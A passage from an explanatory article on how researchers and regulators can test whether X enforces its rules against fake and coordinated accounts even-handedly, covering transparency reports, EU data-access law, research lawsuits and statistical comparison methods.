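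The last question is what the company gains. OpenAI also needs data centres. In its report, it calls them a foundation of American technological leadership and says that accounts connected to the second campaign had spread false claims about OpenAI. It might therefore want to exaggerate the threat, so its statement that the campaigns achieved very little is more believable than a claim of great influence would have been. X said nothing about reach, which left the impression of a huge foreign campaign and helped its owner's side of the argument.

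X still got several things right. It separated the 200 accounts from the 200,000, so readers of the post could see how small the relevant part was. It acknowledged that the debate was legitimate, which also runs against Musk's interest. Its screenshots were clear enough for Linvill to search. The accounts appear to have been fake, since OpenAI had independently described the same methods and hashtag. X seems to have removed them before anyone noticed them. DiResta, who is critical of the announcement, thinks platforms should disrupt failed operations too.

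### Adding up 800 million suspensions

Most suspensions are never announced and appear only in a total. At the March hearing, Fernández gave MPs a total of 800 million suspensions for manipulation and spam in 2024, as recorded in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). That figure agrees with X's published reports. Its *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* gives 463,960,085 suspensions for the first half of the year, and its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* gives 335,675,897 for the second, or 799.6 million altogether.

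The 800 million suspensions X reported for 2024 show that it runs an enormous automated operation against fake and abusive accounts, but not how many of those accounts were state-backed. Fernández named Russia as the most active state, with China and Iran also prominent, but gave MPs no separate number for state-backed accounts. Engadget's *X says it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024* nevertheless reported that X had suspended all 800 million to combat state-backed campaigns.

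Political networks probably account for a tiny share of the suspensions. The six networks of 2022 had 1,955 accounts in total, or about 2.4 for every million accounts that X suspended in 2024. If X had found six similarly sized networks and spared them all on its owner's orders, the total would still have rounded to 800 million.

The total also doesn't show how much manipulation was left. Suspensions fell by 28% between the two halves of 2024, which could mean that spammers opened fewer accounts, that X got worse at finding them, or that X raised its threshold. To choose among these explanations, a reader needs an estimate of prevalence, meaning the share of accounts or posts on the platform that are fake. In its report for the second half of 2024, X estimates that 0.0075% of posts broke its rule on hateful conduct and gives rates for nine other policy areas, but none for platform manipulation.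 Meta has for years estimated what percentage of Facebook's monthly users are fake, alongside the number of accounts it removes.

Outsiders can test how much manipulation a platform misses. In 2019, researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia spent €300 on fake comments, likes, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of what they had bought was still online. The test covered a small sample of commercial fakes and is now old, but it shows how to estimate the share of fake activity a platform fails to remove, which suspension counts don't include. A similar test could check whether fake support for a platform's owner stays online longer than fake criticism.

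### Errors that X measures but doesn't publish

X warns in both reports that its enforcement data may include false positives and do not account for false negatives, the violations it missed. It gives no error rate for manipulation, though it does measure errors. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter to another parliamentary committee, lists measures that X may use to monitor its systems, including the false positive rate, the appeal rate and the share of appeals that succeed. X also tracks how often its moderators agree with the automated decision. The letter gives no results for any of these, so an MP or regulator could ask for the figures, which X very probably has.

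X's reports show how many decisions involved a person. In the first half of 2024, X attributed 2,787,131 manipulation and spam suspensions to human review. In the second half it attributed 183,343, a fall of 93%, while automated suspensions fell by 27%. X doesn't explain the change. Someone auditing political labels would want to know whether reviewers handed simple spam over to software, which would be sensible, or X had fewer people looking at difficult cases.

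Comparisons over time are harder still, because X has changed its categories. When MPs asked whether there was more misinformation on the platform than a year earlier, Fernández gave 465.9 million suspensions for "Platform Manipulation and Spam" from October 2023 to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" in the following twelve months. The second figure is 39% lower, but it may cover less, because X's authenticity policy now lists content spam and engagement spam separately from coordination.

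The first figure is also hard to reconcile with X's own reports. X reported 464.0 million suspensions for January to June 2024, which leaves only 1.9 million for the other six months of Fernández's period. Those six months include July to September 2024, and X reported 335.7 million suspensions for July to December. For both sources to be right, nearly all of the 335.7 million would have had to happen between October and December, at about 111 million a month. That three-month total would exceed the 282.6 million that X gave for the twelve months starting in October. X may have counted in different ways, for instance by leaving out suspensions it later reversed, or someone may have made a mistake. Simple arithmetic can reveal such discrepancies, which are a good reason to ask a company for its definitions before drawing a trend from its totals.

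Journalists can also take very different numbers from the same document. When X published the first of the two reports, ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover* reported that the company had suspended nearly 5.3 million accounts. That figure is accurate for ten other policy areas, but it excludes the 464 million suspensions for manipulation and spam, which X reported separately.

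### Reports that describe each network

Totals are a poor way to show even-handedness, and some companies publish more detail. Ali Law of TikTok told the MPs that the company reports each month on every covert network it disrupts. For each network, it lists the country of operation, the target audience, the number of accounts and followers, and whether the operators tried to return. A reader can sort such a list by country and check whether any country is missing.

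David Agranovich, who leads Meta's work against such operations, said Meta now reports on them twice a year, describing their methods and giving clues for finding them on other services. For Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates news websites, Meta has published more than 6,000 web domains, X accounts and other identifiers. The list is useful for checking X as well as Meta, because anyone can look up the X accounts on it and see which are still active, as the Stanford group did with accounts Meta had identified. X might have good reasons to disagree with Meta about an account, but it would have to give them.

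These reports can be selective too, since a company that ignored a friendly network would not list it. Meta's published error estimate doesn't help, because it covers all its rules together. Still, a description of each network makes an omission easier to notice, because researchers who have followed a particular operator will look for it. Later in March the MPs' committee said it was "dissatisfied" with every company's work against foreign interference, and urged the government to make the companies open their algorithms to the public (MLex's *Platforms face UK lawmakers’ calls for algorithm transparency under online safety law* (2026)).

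### What EU law requires on accuracy

Article 15 of the DSA goes further than these voluntary reports. It requires platforms, other than most small ones, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year, and Article 42 requires the largest to do so every six months. For automated moderation, a platform must describe its precise purposes, give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and list its safeguards. The largest platforms must also break down the accuracy figures by each official EU language and have an independent auditor check their compliance.

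For the first two years each company chose its own layout, which made the reports hard to compare. In November 2024 the European Commission adopted standard templates, with common categories and reporting periods. Platforms had to start collecting data in this form on 1 July 2025 and publish the first reports using it in early 2026. Researchers can now compare companies' figures without first working out what each column means.

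But the law doesn't define accuracy, and the error rate depends heavily on the choice of measure. X's EU figures for April to September 2024 show 79.9 million automated suspensions for manipulation and spam, and 237,000 complaints from suspended users, of which about 59,000 succeeded. (The complaints cover suspensions under every rule, but manipulation accounts for the great majority.) Successful complaints are 25% of all complaints but only about 0.07% of automated suspensions. Neither is the real error rate, because many people whom X wrongly suspended won't have complained. If only one in ten wrongly suspended users won an appeal, X made 590,000 mistakes, or 0.7% of automated suspensions.

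X tracks how often its moderators and classifiers agree, but both follow the company's guidelines. If the owner had those guidelines slanted, the two could agree almost perfectly while mislabelling the same people. Outside reviewers would provide a better indicator by judging a random sample of suspended accounts against the public rule, with access to the login evidence.

The breakdown by language helps because a classifier that works well in German may work badly in Hungarian, and a controlling owner might care more about one country's politics than another's. But it won't reveal bias against one party within a country. Platforms could hardly publish error rates by party, because EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data, and few people would want X to keep a record of how its users vote. Regulators could instead ask for error rates by topic or target country.

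The categories in the EU's database of moderation decisions also overlap. Inauthentic accounts come under scams and fraud, while foreign information manipulation comes under civic discourse and elections. An account that poses as an American and complains about electricity bills for a Chinese client fits both. A company could hide a political network by filing it under scams, and readers couldn't tell from the totals.

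### Attempts to compel reports in the United States

California tried to require something similar in 2022 with a law called AB 587. Social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue had to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and describe any policies on these subjects. They also had to count the posts, accounts and groups they had flagged in each category, the actions they took, and the appeals they granted. The attorney general would publish the reports, so Californians would have had a regular count of what X flagged as foreign political interference.

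X sued in September 2023, arguing that the law forced it to take positions on contested subjects and that its real aim was to pressure platforms into removing lawful speech. California answered that it was requiring ordinary factual disclosure to consumers, much like a product label. The trial judge agreed with California and refused to block the law, but in September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X on the most important parts. It reasoned that a company expresses an opinion when it says what it counts as extremism or disinformation, and that the state needs a very strong justification for compelling it to do so.

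California settled, and in March 2025 the trial court permanently barred the state from enforcing those provisions against X. As a result, X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), filed the following month, omits the definitions, the related policies and all the statistics on flagged content. It consists mostly of the company's terms and policies, with a general description of how its automated systems work and how it responds to users' reports. In a change relevant to manipulation labels, X had combined its rules on spam, impersonation, scams and other inauthentic activity into a single authenticity policy, which it says it did "without removing or changing any current policy language". X attached a comparison with the old rules, so readers can check that claim, but the report contains nothing that would help them check how X applied the rules.

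New York passed its own version, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X sued in June 2025, arguing that New York had copied the provisions that the appeals court had just rejected in California. It also argued that the law targeted its views, citing as proof a letter in which the bill's sponsors refused to discuss changes with the company because of its moderation record, and Musk's in particular. That is a fair point about motive, but a legislature can dislike a company and still have a good reason to want its figures.

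The appeals court suggested that a state could pass a narrower law requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates certain kinds of speech, without defining them, or perhaps to publish a sample of removed posts, without explaining why it removed them. Requiring X to publish a random sample of accounts it suspended for manipulation would come closer to this than either statute does, because X wouldn't have to define disinformation or give an opinion on anyone's politics. X would still have to decide how to protect the privacy of people it had suspended by mistake.

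## Getting data the platform does not choose to publish

Suppose forty residents post against a factory that belongs to a platform's owner, while a contractor uses forty phones to post praise for it. To find out whether the platform treated the two groups the same way, an investigator needs both groups' posts and account details from before any removal, to compare how they behaved. The investigator also needs to know what label each account got, when and why, and needs the same records for similar accounts that the platform left alone.

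Anyone who starts collecting after the platform has acted will get little data on the accounts it suspended, because their posts disappear from public view. For example, a biased platform might have 100 fake accounts that attack its owner and 100 that support the owner. If it removes 80 of the attackers and 20 of the supporters, 20 attackers and 80 supporters remain. A fair platform that starts with 40 fake attackers and 160 fake supporters and removes half of each ends up with the same numbers, so someone who sees only live accounts can't tell the two platforms apart.

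Researchers who rely on a platform's own data interface can miss many posts. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe recording what TikTok showed to test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requesting the same posts through TikTok's research interface. Within weeks, 17.7% to 23.3% of the posts were unavailable, often because they broke TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts.

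Investigators have six ways of getting some of the missing data:

| Route | Posts from before removal | Label and reason | Similar accounts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, DSA Article 40(12) | Only if collected in time | Rarely | Yes |
| Internal data, DSA Article 40(4) | Yes, if the platform kept them | Yes | Yes |
| Scraping | Only if collected in time | Only labels that users can see | Yes |
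| Archives of suspended accounts | Yes | The suspension, but not the reason | Yes, if the archive kept them |
| Data donated by users | Yes, for the donors | The reason the user was given | Only if they volunteer |
| Test accounts | Only the investigator's own | The reason the platform states | Only the investigator's own |

### Public data under Article 40(12)

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large online platforms to give researchers any publicly accessible data on their service without undue delay. Researchers don't need a university post, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect personal data, and study systemic risks in the EU. The DSA names coordinated manipulation as a factor in those risks, so a study of how X handles it should qualify.

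Twitter had long given researchers more than this voluntarily. From 2021 its free academic programme let thousands of them download up to 10 million posts a month each. X closed the programme in spring 2023 and left researchers only its commercial service, according to the European Commission's decision of December 2025. That service charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts, $5,000 for a million, and at least $42,000 for larger volumes. If users write 300 million posts a day, a million a month is about one post in 9,000. One survey found that researchers had halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects by November 2023. Those who regained access later couldn't fully recover the data they had missed, because information on inauthentic accounts often disappears within weeks.

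The year after X cut access, Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The Commission has also opened proceedings over Article 40(12) against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and two shopping platforms.

The DSA began to apply to X in August 2023. For the next ten weeks, X offered researchers only the paid service and, it later said, a general email address for EU questions. It hadn't told researchers they could apply through that address, and none did. In November it opened an application form and received 151 requests in two months. By 8 May 2024 it had approved 12 applicants and rejected 243, a success rate of 4.7%.

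The Commission found that X read the law too narrowly. In 123 of the rejections, X said the research didn't appear to be "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. X refused one large project because it covered misinformation in general, and later argued that the researchers should have connected their subject to X's own algorithms. The Commission replied that the DSA also covers risks from how people use a service. X also rejected some applicants from outside the EU, although the law does not require applicants to be based there. X's application form asked about board members, shareholders and indirect funding, and two researchers feared that X was trying to find out who funds the whole field.

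X was slow to review applications and limited the access it granted. Three employees handled applications alongside other work, and X approved nobody before 26 January 2024. Successful applicants got about six months of access and a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter had allowed. One asked for more in March 2024 and still had no decision by late September. X's terms also banned *scraping* (using software to copy what a website displays), so university ethics boards were reluctant to approve projects that relied on it.

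Even with a generous quota, anyone studying enforcement would have lacked some information, because the interface X provided for data didn't return everything users could see. For instance, it omitted the restrictions X places on engagement with some posts.

### X's defence

X argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission hadn't written the detailed rules it had promised. The Commission answered that those rules concern internal data, and that the duty to share public data applies without them. X also said it had to protect its users, since a hostile government might pose as a researcher. But X was selling the same data to commercial customers, and in its standard rejection email it invited researchers to look at the paid options.

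Some of X's other points are better. It objected that the Commission had examined only four rejections in depth and had picked ones that looked bad, which can't show how often X was wrong. The Commission did list eight more that it thought unjustified, a large number compared with 12 approvals. X also warned that judging it against Twitter's voluntary programme would discourage companies from doing more than the law requires, and noted that one applicant had asked for only 250,000 posts a month. The Commission conceded that six months of access was not in itself a breach, and that it couldn't prove separately that X's conduct had deterred people from applying.

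The Commission thought X's conduct hinted at a strategy to avoid independent scrutiny. Cost-cutting would explain the prices and the tiny review team equally well, but not the questions about board members. Nothing in the decision suggests that X restricted data to hide biased labels, but the restrictions would have hidden any that existed.

### The July 2026 action plan

About €40 million of X's €120 million fine was for failures over researchers' access. The Commission accepted X's plan to correct them on 15 July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*. X promised free access, faster and better screening of applications, and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to carry out the plan, and must then submit an external audit and follow all of its recommendations (European Commission's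 *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

The European Board for Digital Services, the national regulators' joint body, said on 15 June that the changes were only partly adequate. It judged the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points that X has to take into account. X's deadline is in mid-January 2027, so the first outside check of its promises is still to come.

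Bekavac and Palmieri welcome the plan but doubt that it settles what data researchers will get. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate". It may still use technical means to block scrapers that its terms no longer forbid, and it could filter the data as other platforms do. Meta's research tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts that test accounts saw, because it excludes accounts below a certain number of followers. TikTok's tool returned only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser. The missing fields largely recorded the platform's own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that it had reduced a post's reach, which are the data a test of even-handedness needs most.

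Researchers who can't get data from X can also sue. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that researchers had won a legal fight for access to X's data under the DSA.

### Internal data under Article 40(4)

Article 40(4) covers data that the public never sees, so it is the only one of the six routes that could give outside researchers classifier scores, thresholds, login evidence and allowlists. In July 2025 the Commission set out how this access works in a *delegated act*, a detailed regulation that supplements a law (European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025)). The act's introductory text gives examples of what researchers can request, including data about moderation systems and archives of moderated content.

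A good request would cover accounts the platform left alone as well as those it suspended. It might ask for every account that posted about data centres over three months and scored above the manipulation threshold, with the score, the rule, any human decision and the outcome. The high-scoring accounts that received no penalty would be the most informative, because they would include any network that someone had protected.

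So far researchers have barely been able to use this route. In May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help start the first requests (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026)). The regulators were then still assessing applications and preparing guidance, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. By 16 September the regulators hadn't approved any applications, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

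The conditions explain some of the delay. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists. They need a data management plan, a privacy impact assessment and security that meets international standards, and must apply separately for each platform. A regulator in the researcher's own country can help, but the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For X, Meta and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

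Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither Article 40 nor the delegated act defines "data", which lets platforms reduce it to aggregated, anonymised sets they have prepared in advance. Such a set might be little more than another monthly total of suspensions. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, though it must propose an alternative.

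Under Article 40(1), the Commission and the national regulator can demand data themselves, without waiting for a researcher, to check whether a platform complies with the DSA.

### Scraping

Scraping collects what users see, including labels, without the platform choosing what to supply. The Commission considers scraping necessary for checking whether a platform's official data is complete. It takes some engineering, because platforms limit how much one visitor can load, and it can be legally risky. Terms that X introduced in November 2024 set damages of $15,000 for every million posts someone collects beyond a daily limit of a million.

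In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform, alleging that it had scraped the site and improperly used a commercial analytics tool. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. It didn't sue for defamation, which would have meant showing that the reports were false. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

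The group won partly because California has a strong law against suits that aim to silence critics. Researchers elsewhere may not have that protection, and the amended terms X has promised in the EU would cover only researchers eligible under the DSA.

### Archives that keep suspended accounts

Researchers can study accounts that have vanished if someone archived their posts early enough. They pick a topic, save every post about it as it appears, and check later which accounts are still live. X shows different notices for suspended accounts and accounts that no longer exist, so researchers can usually tell the platform's decisions from the users' own. They can then use the saved posts to see how the suspended accounts behaved and whether similar ones survived.

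Kurt Thomas and colleagues used this method in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (2011), collecting 1.8 billion tweets over seven months and identifying 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended. Twitter had caught most of the spammers within a day of their first tweet, so collecting posts once a week would have missed them. A similar archive at Clemson University let Darren Linvill check X's announcement about data centres.

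This is probably the best method for someone without inside access, but the archive covers only the topics and languages that its creator chose beforehand, and it doesn't record why an account disappeared. The platform might have suspended a critic for selling counterfeit watches in posts that the archive never collected.

Contracts also limit what researchers can keep and share. X's developer rules require them to delete posts that X has removed, and to do so within 24 hours if X asks in writing. The terms for researchers under Article 40(12) also bar them from passing data to almost anyone outside their own organisation, which makes it hard for a second team to check their work. A researcher who wants a lasting archive should get legal advice before the first download. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, is a free fallback for well-known accounts but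 has few copies of obscure ones.

### Data that users donate

Users can ask a platform for the data it holds about them and give it to a researcher. The DSA requires platforms to send users a notice explaining why they suspended an account or reduced its reach, and users can share these notices too. Collecting them is an inexpensive way to find out what the platform told people, and might reveal that it cited different rules for similar conduct.

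Users can sometimes get more information through the courts than a platform's notice gives them. In 2023, X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, which made it harder to find in searches. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X's explanation was too vague and that it had to tell him more about the automated decision.

People who run fake networks won't donate their data, so data donation may show that a platform wrongly labelled residents but never that it left a fake network alone. People who feel mistreated are also more likely to volunteer. A researcher can reduce that bias by recruiting a panel before any suspensions happen and including people from both sides of the argument.

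Owners of other platforms have obstructed data donation too. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research.

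### Test accounts

Investigators can also create accounts and watch what the platform does to them or shows them. Because investigators control everything the accounts do, they can make two that differ only in which side of an issue they support. But accounts that post under invented names are fake accounts, which platforms forbid, and a large set of them would be a small influence operation. Accounts used only for reading are easier to justify. Investigators can use them to record which labelled posts appear in a feed, but not to find out who decided on the labels.

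Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, used the method in November 2023 to show adverts from large companies appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued within days, saying that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and had refreshed the page until the pairings appeared. The case went to a federal court in Texas, where the state's law against suits over speech doesn't apply, and in August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss it. By July 2025, with the case undecided, Media Matters had legal bills of about $15 million, according to The New York Times, and had laid off staff.

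X's complaint about the method had some merit, whatever its motive for suing. A screenshot proves that something can happen, but not how often it does. Investigators should publish how they set up each account, how many pages it loaded, and a rate, such as 3 labelled posts in every 1,000. This makes the study more rigorous and easier to defend in court.

### Reasons for limiting access

Platforms have good reasons not to give data to everyone who calls themselves a researcher. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data on up to 87 million people through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Data about manipulation is especially sensitive because it mixes real people with impostors. A list of suspected fake accounts from an authoritarian country might contain dissidents who hide their names for safety,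 and login records could reveal where they live.

Researchers could also weaken detection by publishing the exact signals a classifier uses, because operators would change their behaviour to avoid them. X told the Commission that scrapers can send millions or even billions of requests and slow the service for everyone. The Commission answered that few people would qualify as researchers, and that X could still check who was scraping.

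These are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. Researchers can replace names with codes, report patterns instead of individual accounts, and delay publishing technical details. The DSA's introductory text also suggests *data vaults*, secure systems in which researchers analyse the data without taking a copy. But if the platform runs the vault, it may be able to see every search, and its owner could learn which network a researcher suspects before the research is finished. A regulator or university could run the vault instead.

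## Comparing how similar accounts are treated

An investigator who has data on both sides of an argument can test for selective enforcement by picking one written rule and finding the accounts on each side that broke it, using evidence that doesn't come from the platform. They then work out what share of each side's rule-breakers the platform punished, and check whether the gap is bigger than chance would produce. Finally, they repeat the comparison for accounts that kept the rule, to see whether one side is wrongly punished more often.

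The groups compared should be accounts that support the owner's interests and accounts that oppose them, a split that may not match party lines. A platform could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still remove opponents of data centres more readily than supporters.

### Rates instead of counts

Suppose camp A supports a platform's owner and has 400 coordinated accounts, while camp B opposes him and has 100. The platform suspends 350 of A's accounts and 90 of B's. The owner could claim that he suspends almost four times as many of his supporters' accounts as his opponents', but the suspension rates are 87.5% for A and 90% for B.

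Chance could easily explain the remaining gap of 2.5 points. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by luck alone. The two camps together have a suspension rate of 0.88, so:

*z* = (0.900 − 0.875) / √(0.88 × 0.12 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 0.025 / 0.036 ≈ 0.7

Investigators usually take a gap seriously when *z* is above about 2, which chance alone produces roughly one time in twenty. On a fair platform, a *z* of 0.7 or more would occur about half the time. The platform could still be unfair, because the same data would also fit a true rate for camp B anywhere from four points lower than camp A's to nine points higher.

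Now suppose the platform suspends 90 accounts in each camp. It has removed 22.5% of the owner's fake supporters and 90% of his fake critics, and *z* is 12.6, even though the equal counts look even-handed.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. Say camp A has 10,000 genuine accounts and camp B has 40,000, and the platform wrongly suspends 50 of A's and 200 of B's. Camp B has four times as many wrongful suspensions, but the error rate is 0.5% in both camps. If the platform had wrongly suspended 400 of B's accounts, B's error rate would be 1%, twice A's.

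| | Camp A | Camp B | Rates | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes suspended, even treatment | 350 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 87.5% and 90% | 0.7 |
| Fakes suspended, A protected | 90 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 22.5% and 90% | 12.6 |
| Genuine accounts suspended, even treatment | 50 of 10,000 | 200 of 40,000 | 0.5% and 0.5% | 0 |
| Genuine accounts suspended, B penalised | 50 of 10,000 | 400 of 40,000 | 0.5% and 1% | 4.7 |

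The fair platform in the first and third rows wrongly suspended the same share of genuine accounts in both camps, but camp B's supporters could quote another true statistic that makes it look biased. Of the 290 camp B accounts it suspended, 200 (69%) belonged to real people, compared with 50 of 400 (12.5%) in camp A. The percentages differ only because camp B has more real supporters and fewer fakes. To compare camps, an investigator should divide the number of wrongful suspensions by the number of genuine accounts, not by the total number of suspensions.

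### The 2020 suspensions

Conservatives had long complained that Twitter suspended them more than liberals, and around the 2020 US election it did. For a paper in Nature, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the election in October 2020, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh (2024), *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

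Before the election, the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the other group. To measure this, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, which gave about the same result. The difference held up even when only Republicans did the rating, as the libertarian magazine Reason noted in *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*.

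A neutral rule could produce such a gap. Suppose a platform suspends 30% of the people who often share unreliable links and 3% of everyone else, whatever their politics. If 60% of one side and 5% of the other often share such links, the platform will suspend 19.2% of the first side and 4.35% of the second.

The paper doesn't establish that this is what happened. It concludes that a gap in suspensions isn't by itself evidence of bias, and Mosleh adds that the analysis can't rule bias out either. Reason pointed out that nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these accounts. Linking to an unreliable site didn't in itself break Twitter's rules. The nine months also included the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol, when Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Some of the gap may come from that decision.

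*Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collects fourteen scholars' replies to an inquiry that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in early 2025. Most thought conservatives' behaviour explained the gap. David Broniatowski of George Washington University reported a similar pattern on Facebook, which had removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. He blamed flawed enforcement, since Facebook had removed some pro-vaccine content too. Filippo Menczer of Indiana University said his own older studies, which found no platform bias, couldn't rule out that some platforms were now censoring political content. Mosleh's data has the same limit, because it describes Twitter two years before Musk bought it.

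The paper also found that the pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, according to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*. If so, Twitter may have suspended many of them for being fake rather than for what they shared. But researchers estimate such likelihoods from public behaviour, so some of those accounts may have been human.

An investigator can partly check whether a suspension was related to the conduct in question by looking at the user's account and other posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) took users whose tweets its annotators had judged and collected everything else those users posted in the same 24 hours of September 2022. The suspended users tended to have newer accounts with lower reputations and posted more rule-breaking material in their other tweets, so the judged tweet was probably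 only part of the reason for their suspension.

### Judges the platform doesn't control

The test needs somebody independent to decide who broke the rule. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) relies on X's users to judge which posts are misleading. A Community Note needs approval from raters who usually disagree, so one side can't easily push a note through. Of 19,569 English-language notes approved this way between January 2023 and June 2024, 70% were on posts by Republicans and 30% on posts by Democrats.

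The researchers also checked whether Republicans simply posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats still outnumbered Republicans, even though the Republican share had grown a lot since Musk's takeover.

Community Notes, though, may never attach a note to a false post that splits people along party lines, because its system estimates raters' ideology and looks for agreement between raters who differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that this is built into the design.

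Users' ratings are little help in detecting manipulation, because a fake account posing as a local resident can post something true about electricity bills. Better evidence comes from networks that another company has exposed, court cases, leaked contracts, and fake accounts that researchers bought themselves. An investigator could take every network that Meta, TikTok and OpenAI described in one year, look for its accounts on X, sort those accounts by whose interests they served, and compare how many X had suspended in each group. Those companies have interests too, so using several lists is safer than relying on one.

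### What can spoil the result

The worst mistake is to rely on the platform's own list of fake accounts. In the example where the platform protects camp A, that list would contain 90 accounts from each camp, all suspended. Anyone who treated the list as accurate would calculate a 100% suspension rate for both camps and wrongly conclude that the platform treats them equally.

The platform also sees signals that outsiders can't. For example, it might suspend 95% of coordinated accounts that share a phone and 20% of the others, regardless of politics. This rule would produce the suspension rates of 22.5% for camp A and 90% for camp B if about 3% of camp A's coordinated accounts and 93% of camp B's shared phones, which could happen if camp A had hired a more careful contractor. Calculating how uneven the hidden signal would have to be gives a regulator with access to login records a specific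 claim to check.

Accounts in a network aren't independent of each other either, although the calculation of *z* assumes they are. A platform often removes a whole network in one decision, so 100 suspensions may be closer to one piece of evidence than to 100. Suppose the accounts come in networks of 20 and outcomes within a network have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times larger, and the *z* of 12.6 falls to 3.9. If all 100 of camp B's accounts belonged to one network, no statistical adjustment could make the comparison valid.

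Small samples are more likely to hide bias than to show bias that isn't there. With forty accounts on each side, a platform that suspended 90% of one side and 70% of the other would pass the usual significance test about four times in ten.

Investigators can also fool themselves by choosing the comparison after seeing the results. Someone who tests twenty topics, countries or time periods on a fair platform has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Investigators can guard against this by publishing the rule, the accounts, the dates and the test before looking at the outcomes, and by reporting every comparison they made.

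### Pairs, test accounts and before-and-after comparisons

The simplest comparison pairs each account from one camp with an account from the other that is similar in whatever else leads to suspension. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of moderation during the war in Ukraine, cites earlier findings that Twitter was quicker to suspend accounts that were new, very active or toxic in their language. For a manipulation rule, the pairs should also match on signs of coordination, such as how often each account posted the same links within minutes of other accounts.

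The analysis then ignores every pair in which both accounts got the same treatment. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the platform suspended only the owner's critic in 18 and only the owner's supporter in 4. On a fair platform, each of those 22 pairs should be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 230 tries.

Closely matched accounts are hard to find. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) matched left-wing and right-wing channels by type and popularity, but it paired David Pakman, who had 855,800 followers, with Ben Shapiro, who had 2.7 million.

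Comparing two treatments of the same subject avoids this problem. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Wikipedia's biographies of politicians with those in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Musk's xAI launched in October 2025. The comparison covered 1,614 politicians by November 2026. On average, Grokipedia shifted the Republicans' biographies to the right but did not shift the Democrats'. The equivalent for manipulation labels would be to compare how two platforms labelled a network that operated on both.

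Researchers can also create matched accounts of their own. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas from census and survey data and had a language model play each one on X, choosing which posts to like and whom to follow. Each persona had 80 accounts. Some kept its true profile, and others showed X a different age, gender or location. Since the model played the same persona on all 80, any consistent difference in what the accounts saw had to come from X's response to the profile.

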